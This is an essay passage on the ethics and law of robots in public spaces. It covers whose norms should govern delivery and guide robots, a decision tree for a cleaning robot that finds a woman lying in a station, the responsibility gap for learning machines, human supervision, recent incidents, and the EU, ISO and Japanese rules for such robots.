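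The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires human oversight of autonomous mobile machines. Van der Schoor and colleagues complain that it doesn't specify when and how people should exercise this oversight. They see this as a particular problem for guide robots in city centres, where no technical staff are nearby. In the busier Seoul district, an employee watched the robots from a distance, which is better than having no one nearby. But Cheon and Shin also saw an operator retreat into a shop so that a customer would not see him. A pedestrian in trouble can't ask a hidden operator for help, so supervisors should be easy to find, or the robot should display a phone number that reaches them.

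### Whose norms apply in public

Every rule proposed so far depends on values that people may not share. Some would rather have quick deliveries than empty pavements, and some would accept more cameras in return for more safety. Misselhorn would let a private robot follow its user's values but would have generally binding laws govern a public one.

The case for making delivery robots follow the law is persuasive because the alternatives are worse. If a robot did whatever its customer wanted, an impatient customer could make it push through a crowd. If it followed the manufacturer's values, a private company would be deciding how people share a pavement. The people who have to step aside for the robot can at least influence the law by voting.

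Misselhorn argues that moral disagreement does not prevent such laws. Germans disagree deeply about abortion and assisted dying, yet most accept the legal rules as tolerable, and the rules can change, as they did in 2020 when the Constitutional Court struck down a ban on organised help with suicide. She also notes that the comparison is weak in one respect, because those laws limit what people may choose but leave the choice to them, whereas a robot needs a definite instruction. A law can forbid robots to obstruct pedestrians, but it will not specify whether a robot should wait four seconds or ten before asking someone to move.

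Parliament could set limits on the robots, such as a duty to keep kerb ramps clear, and the city could attach local conditions to a permit, such as hours and routes. The company would choose the remaining settings and publish them so that people could object. This would be slow, and robots are often on the street before the rules are settled. The Seoul robots, for example, began under a two-year exemption from road traffic rules. Such a trial is a reasonable way to learn what rules a city needs, provided that the authorities consult other people as well as the customers before extending it.

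A majority can also overlook the needs of a minority. Most voters don't use a wheelchair and might accept robots that sometimes block a ramp. Democratic rules for robots therefore need the same limits as other laws, including protection against discrimination. The line between private and public is also less clear than it sounds. A shopping centre is private property, but a child in it is as much a passer-by as one in the street. The rules should depend on who is affected by the robot's decisions, so the owner's preferences should not be enough there either.

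### A traveller on the floor

Suppose a cleaning robot finds a woman lying still in a station corridor late at night. It asks whether she needs help, and she says, "Leave me alone." At home, she could have told a care robot in advance how long to wait before calling anyone. The station robot has no information about her, so it needs a public rule. The following tree gives one, with reasons, in the style of Bendel's annotated decision trees.

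| Branch | If no | If yes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she answer a quiet question from two metres away? | Call an ambulance and staff, and stay | Go to the next question | Someone who cannot answer has not refused help |
| Is there visible danger, such as blood, laboured breathing, frost or a platform edge? | Go to the next question | Call staff, tell her so, and wait at a distance | The harm may be serious, and a robot cannot examine her |
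| Does she sound confused? | Tell her how to get help, then leave | Call staff, tell her so, and wait at a distance | A head injury, severe cold or low blood sugar can impair her judgement |
| Is she still there after the time set by the station's rules? | Do nothing more | Ask a trained person to look in on her | Her condition may have changed since she refused |
| Did the robot call anyone? | Delete the pictures | Keep them until staff close the case | Her privacy matters, but so does a record of what happened |

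In this case she answers clearly and nothing looks dangerous, so the robot leaves. In the tree, her refusal is a wish that the robot should respect, because an adult may want to be alone for private reasons. It is also evidence that she is conscious and can speak. In the second and third branches, that evidence is not enough on its own, since people who badly need a doctor sometimes send one away.

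The obvious objection is that the robot calls staff against her will based on a guess. It may mistake a speech impairment or a foreign accent for confusion. The harm from a wrong call, which seems small compared with that of a missed stroke, depends on who comes. A paramedic or social worker who asks how she is disturbs her only briefly. But if guards throw her out into the cold, the robot has made her worse off, and other people who sleep in the station will learn to lie down where it cannot find them.

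The order of the decision branches is a matter of machine ethics, and keeping the brushes away from the hair of a woman lying on a station floor is a matter of safety engineering. People should decide how long to wait and whom to send, and they can start from existing law. In Germany, for example, it is a crime to withhold help in an accident when help is necessary and can reasonably be expected. That duty applies to people, not robots, and it does not settle whether the woman has had an accident, though a trained person who goes to look can usually tell.

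## Responsibility for what a public robot does

A woman on a station floor who asks a cleaning robot to leave her alone may have a head injury. If the robot does as she asks and she dies, her family will want to know who is to blame. Even most defenders of functional moral agency would not blame the robot, and some philosophers argue that, with certain robots, it may be unfair to blame any person either.

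### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. The operating manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by describing what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, so the person who lit it is responsible if it burns down a house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

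A machine that learns during use may do things that no manual describes. Matthias imagines an advanced version of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, that experiments with its gait to save battery power. It discovers galloping, which the manufacturer did not program and the parents did not ask for, then collides with a small child and injures him. A machine that learns by trial and error must make some errors, so its makers cannot remove them all beforehand.

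Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, developed the argument for autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, although nobody programmed or ordered it to. In a general form, the argument goes as follows:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if she intended or could have foreseen it, and could have prevented it.
2. The makers of a learning machine cannot foresee what it will do in a particular situation, because that depends partly on what it has learned since it left them.
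3. The people who use the machine do not choose its actions and often cannot stop them in time.
4. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine itself.
5. If such a machine causes a harm that nobody intended, there may therefore be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Sparrow defends the fourth step by arguing that blame makes sense only where punishment does, and that a machine cannot suffer as punishment requires. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but not mature enough to answer for what they do. Since a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, he concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

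### Which premises hold for public robots

The second premise is weak for a delivery robot, whose software usually changes when the manufacturer sends an update, not while the robot is working. Even if the robot did learn on the street, its makers would not need to foresee a particular accident to be responsible for it. Drivers can't know which child will run into the road, but we still expect them to slow down near a school. Matthias correctly objects that statistics don't guarantee what one machine will do next, but people can take precautions against a kind of accident without predicting each case. A company that lets a toy robot dog change its gait can foresee that the dog may run faster in homes with small children, and it can limit the speed.

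The premise that makers cannot predict what a robot will do is more plausible for a humanoid guide that uses a language model, since nobody can foresee its exact sentences. But its makers know that language models sometimes invent facts, so they can make the guide take platform numbers from the timetable system. If they don't, and the guide sends a blind traveller to the wrong platform, they cannot excuse themselves by saying that they couldn't predict that sentence.

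Matthias also assumes that society cannot do without learning machines. That may be true of medical diagnosis or traffic control, but a station can manage without a talking guide, so installing one is a choice. Sparrow accepts that if the manufacturer has disclosed a weakness, responsibility passes to whoever uses the machine anyway, just as an officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will miss. He thinks holding the user responsible stops being fair once a weapon really chooses its own targets. Today's public robots are closer to artillery, because a company gives them their destinations and tasks.

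Some accidents will still be nobody's fault, as with falling branches. Matthias gives the example of a Mars rover that falls into a hole in a sandstorm while a technician on Earth is steering it. Society bears the loss. The gap for public robots is therefore smaller than the argument implies, covering only harms that nobody had reason to expect and that reasonable precautions would not have prevented.

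The dead woman's family may also want things other than blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps. There may be nobody who is culpable, nobody who can explain and justify what happened to those affected, no official who answers for it to the public, or nobody who regards preventing such harm as part of their job. One gap can occur without the others. A railway company might have an engineer who can explain every branch of the robot's decision tree, even though nobody did anything wrong. Or the company might clearly have been careless, while nobody there can explain why the robot left.

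### Sharing, accepting and insuring responsibility

One reply is that many people can share the responsibility. Schulzke argues against Sparrow in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command allows responsibility for autonomous weapons to be shared in this way. In the station case, the manufacturer might answer for the sensors, the railway company for the robot's tasks and the night manager for ignoring its calls. If an executive had set a long wait before anyone checked on the woman to save on staff, he would bear more responsibility than the programmer who entered the number.

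An army has a single hierarchy, but a public robot may depend on a manufacturer, a software supplier, an operating company and a contractor with remote staff, and each can blame the others. Sharing responsibility works only if the companies agree in advance who must do what, and it does not make anyone blameworthy if they all did their part properly.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A director of the railway company might sign a statement that she will answer for whatever the robot does. The family would then have someone to hold responsible, but the director would not be guilty of what the robot did just because she had agreed to answer for it. The promise is more useful before an accident, because it gives her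 a reason to ask how the robot treats people on the floor. She must also have the power to withdraw the robot from service.

Under strict liability, a person has to pay for a harm even if she was not at fault. In German law, for instance, people who keep a dog as a pet are liable if it bites someone, however careful they were. A legal system can apply the same idea to robots because paying compensation and deserving blame are different things. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini 2006) considers both moral responsibility and liability, given how little anyone can predict about a learning robot. Making the company strictly liable is the best way to settle who pays, since it profits from the robot and can insure it. But a rich company may treat compensation as a running cost, and a family can be compensated without learning why the robot acted as it did.

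### What a human supervisor controls

Companies may hope to avoid the responsibility gap by having a person supervise the robot. Misselhorn distinguishes three arrangements, using terms from the military debate. A person "in the loop" makes all the decisions, if necessary by remote control. A person "on the loop" watches a machine that acts by itself and can intervene at any time. If the machine is "out of the loop", nobody can intervene once it has started. One apparent solution is to keep someone on the loop and have her press a button to accept responsibility before the machine starts.

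Misselhorn thinks the responsibility gap can arise even with a person in the loop, for three reasons. First, people cannot pay attention for hours and then react within seconds. Second, the supervisor relies on information from the system itself. Without an independent source, she may have no rational ground for doubting it, and she has further reason to trust the system over her own judgement because it has passed many quality checks. Third, it seems unfair to place the whole burden on her when the programmers' algorithms largely determine what the machine does. Sparrow gives a similar example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft because a computer has marked it as hostile.

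An employee might be watching a delivery robot on a screen when a toddler stands too close for the camera to see. The display shows a clear path, so the employee can stop the robot but has no reason to. If the robot knocks the toddler over, it would be unfair to blame her just because she could have stopped it.

A delivery robot is easier to supervise than a fighter aircraft in one respect, because stopping it rarely harms anyone. The employee can therefore stop it on a slight doubt, without establishing that the display is wrong. But something has to raise that doubt, which could be a separate camera in the station or a passer-by who rings the number on the robot. Misselhorn's second reason is therefore a good argument for giving the employee independent information, and her first is a good argument for limiting how many robots one person watches.

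The idea of meaningful human control came out of the same debate about weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and her own moral role. By this standard, the employee at the screen lacks meaningful control even though she has a stop button. A company could have more control than she does, without steering the robot, if the robot reliably stopped for toddlers and a named manager understood when it might fail to stop.

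### The program, the operator and the owner

Whether anyone meets the conditions for blame depends a great deal on who or what determined the robot's movements.

| Who or what determined the movement | Who might be to blame | Likely excuse | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's own program | Manufacturer, or the company that chose the site | "Nobody could have foreseen this" | Test results, earlier complaints, sensor data |
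| A remote operator | Operator, or her employer | "I couldn't see it" or "I had no time" | What the screen showed, the delay, the number of robots she was watching |
| An owner who misuses the robot | Owner and anyone who helped | "It did that by itself" | Installed movements and a record of commands |

#### The robot's own program

At a technology fair in Riyadh in March 2024, the hand of a humanoid robot named Muhammad appeared to touch a reporter's jacket from behind. According to SBS News, the manufacturer, QSS, said the robot had been acting autonomously and that a review of the video had found no deviation from expected behaviour. That finding makes it harder for QSS to say the contact was a surprise, because if it expected the robot to move its arm like that, it could also expect the arm to touch someone standing close by.

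A robot can cause harm without touching anyone. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *E-Scooter-Unfall in Köln* describes the case of a 13-year-old who rode an e-scooter along a pavement, too close to a woman of 86. She was startled, fell and broke her pelvis. The regional court in Cologne awarded her 11,500 euros without having to establish whether he had touched her. The court's reasoning about cause and effect would also apply to a delivery robot that passes too close to someone, so a company could not defend itself just by showing that the robot's sensors had registered no contact.

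#### A remote operator

Teleoperation may not remove the responsibility gap, even though a person chooses the robot's movements. Matthias's technician was steering by remote control, and we would not blame him, because signals take up to 20 minutes to reach Mars and the sandstorm blocked his view. On a pavement the delay is far shorter, but an operator may still have a narrow view or a poor connection. If she had to watch a dozen robots and take over whichever one got stuck, her employer is more responsible than she is.

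When a program and an operator share control of a robot, it is harder to establish what happened. Without a record of who had control at each moment, the operator can blame the program, and the manufacturer can blame the operator. Companies should therefore log every handover, for the sake of the operator as well as anyone the robot injures.

#### Misuse by the owner

According to Deutschlandfunk's *Sexuelle Belästigung?* (2026), police in Cologne are investigating an incident in the city centre on the night of 10 to 11 October 2026, in which a humanoid robot allegedly touched and sexually harassed a teenage girl. The robot's 16-year-old owner and a 19-year-old companion allegedly filmed and livestreamed it. The police seized the robot and two phones. They suspect a sexual insult, which is an offence in Germany. ABP Live's *Humanoid Robot In Police Custody* (2026), which relays an Associated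 Press report, describes the owner and companion as suspects who have not been charged.

Freund reports in *Roboter belästigt Minderjährige* that the police told the broadcaster ZDF they were still examining whether the robot acted by itself or on instruction. The owner denies the allegation and says the robot bumped into the girl by accident while avoiding a passer-by. Ralf Beck, a control engineer at Düsseldorf's university of applied sciences, thinks such a robot is unlikely to harass anyone without programming or instruction. He explains that an owner can teach it movements, but somebody normally has to trigger them with an app or a remote control.

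If someone triggered the movements on purpose, there is no responsibility gap, because that person intended the act, could foresee its effect and could have refrained from it. It would make no moral difference whether they steered the robot live or started a stored movement. If the owner's account is correct, he did not intend to harass anyone, and the remaining question would be whether it was careless to take the robot into a crowd.

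German criminal law may nevertheless have a gap of its own. SBS News explains that sexual harassment requires physical contact, which the Federal Court of Justice interpreted in 2021 as contact with the offender's own body. One lawyer concludes that a robot's touch does not count, while another regards the robot as an extension of the offender's arm. The legal scholar Frauke Rostalski told ZDF that the offence could apply, because it hardly matters to the victim whether a hand or a tool touches her. She thinks the law is also prepared for a robot that acts by itself, but Marco Gercke, who directs a research institute on cybercrime, says it was not made for that case. These experts disagree about which offence the law provides, which is a different problem from having nobody to blame. Parliament could settle the disagreement by changing a sentence in the criminal code.

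### European law between 2026 and 2028

Three European laws affect these cases, and each applies from a different date. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and expressly includes software. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. In a European case like the K5 accident, the injured boy's parents could ask a court for the manufacturer's video and sensor logs.

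Courts must also consider how a product's ability to learn after its sale affects its safety. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid liability simply by pointing out that the robot learned the dangerous behaviour later. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that its own updates cause. A railway company that substantially modifies its guide robot outside the manufacturer's control can itself count as a manufacturer.

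The directive leaves part of the responsibility gap open, because a manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. Member states may exclude this defence. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not compensate someone merely for feeling humiliated or for having to walk around a robot. If a company carelessly uses a robot that has no defect, or an owner misuses one, the injured person has to rely on national law. The European Commission proposed another directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

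The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is meant to prevent accidents. Manufacturers must assess risks from foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. A machine whose behaviour develops through learning must not go beyond its defined task and space. Its software must record safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. These records are meant to show the authorities that the machine complies with the rules, so an injured person needs the Product Liability Directive to obtain the evidence.

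For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation requires that a supervisor be able to receive information from a distance, stop the machine or move it to a safe position, and get a warning when she needs to intervene. The information must give her a complete and accurate view of the machine's movement and surroundings. Misselhorn's doubt applies here, because the machine may supply that view itself, and a supervisor with no other source cannot tell whether it is complete. The regulation sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise.

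The AI Act imposes further duties on high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed them. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes listed in one of the Act's annexes, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that other EU laws regulate. The annex lists emotion recognition, so the earlier date could apply to a guide robot that tries to read travellers' feelings. The annex does not cover a delivery robot whose AI only navigates and avoids obstacles.

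Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Providers must also enable supervisors to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Companies that use such systems must assign supervision to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties address Misselhorn's concerns more directly than a stop button does, but knowing about automation bias does not give a supervisor a second source of information.

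These duties are separate from the Article 50 duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. A company that fulfils that duty can still be liable when its robot runs over someone's foot.

### What safety standards leave out

Laws of this kind set requirements for manufacturers, and technical standards describe how to meet them. ISO's 2014 standard for personal care robots covers three types: mobile servants, devices that assist a person's movements, and robots that carry people. It deals with hazards such as collisions, unstable loads and failing batteries, but excludes toys, medical devices and robots for military or police use. ISO has been working on a revision for service robots in general, since robots that guide museum visitors or travel along pavements do not fit neatly into any of the three types.

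Standards for industrial robots set detailed limits on how hard a machine may press or strike a person working beside it. The best-known limits come from tests of when 100 healthy adults began to feel pain. They are useful in a factory, but a company that relied on them in a shopping centre would have little evidence about what is safe for a toddler or an 86-year-old woman with brittle bones.

Two-legged humanoids pose an additional problem because cutting the power, which makes most machines safe, may cause a walking robot to fall over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. ISO has begun a separate standard for robots that must actively balance, but it covers industrial workplaces, where operators can keep untrained people away. It would not specify how much space a railway company should leave around a humanoid in a crowded hall.

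The standards also concentrate on physical harm. A robot could meet every limit on speed and force and still follow a woman through a station or make obscene movements in front of her. Force sensors cannot detect insulting behaviour like this. Engineers could reduce some kinds of misuse, for instance by keeping a humanoid's hands away from anyone who has not reached out to it, but an owner who can program new movements may be able to remove such a limit.

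### Japan's rules for pavement robots

Japan's rules focus on the people who put robots on the street. Since April 2023, its Road Traffic Act has included a category for small, remotely operated vehicles, which covers delivery robots. They may travel on pavements at up to 6 kilometres an hour, and must follow the rules for pedestrians and give way to people on foot. Before using one, a company must notify the prefecture's public safety commission of details such as the route and where it will operate the robot from. The operator has a legal duty not to endanger others, and the police can order a dangerous robot to stop.

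Like the director, the company accepts responsibility in advance, but the law requires it to. The authorities know whom to contact before anything happens, and the company cannot later deny responsibility for the robot. The rules work best for a slow vehicle with an identifiable operator and a known route. They would be harder to apply to a privately owned humanoid that someone takes out in public for an evening.
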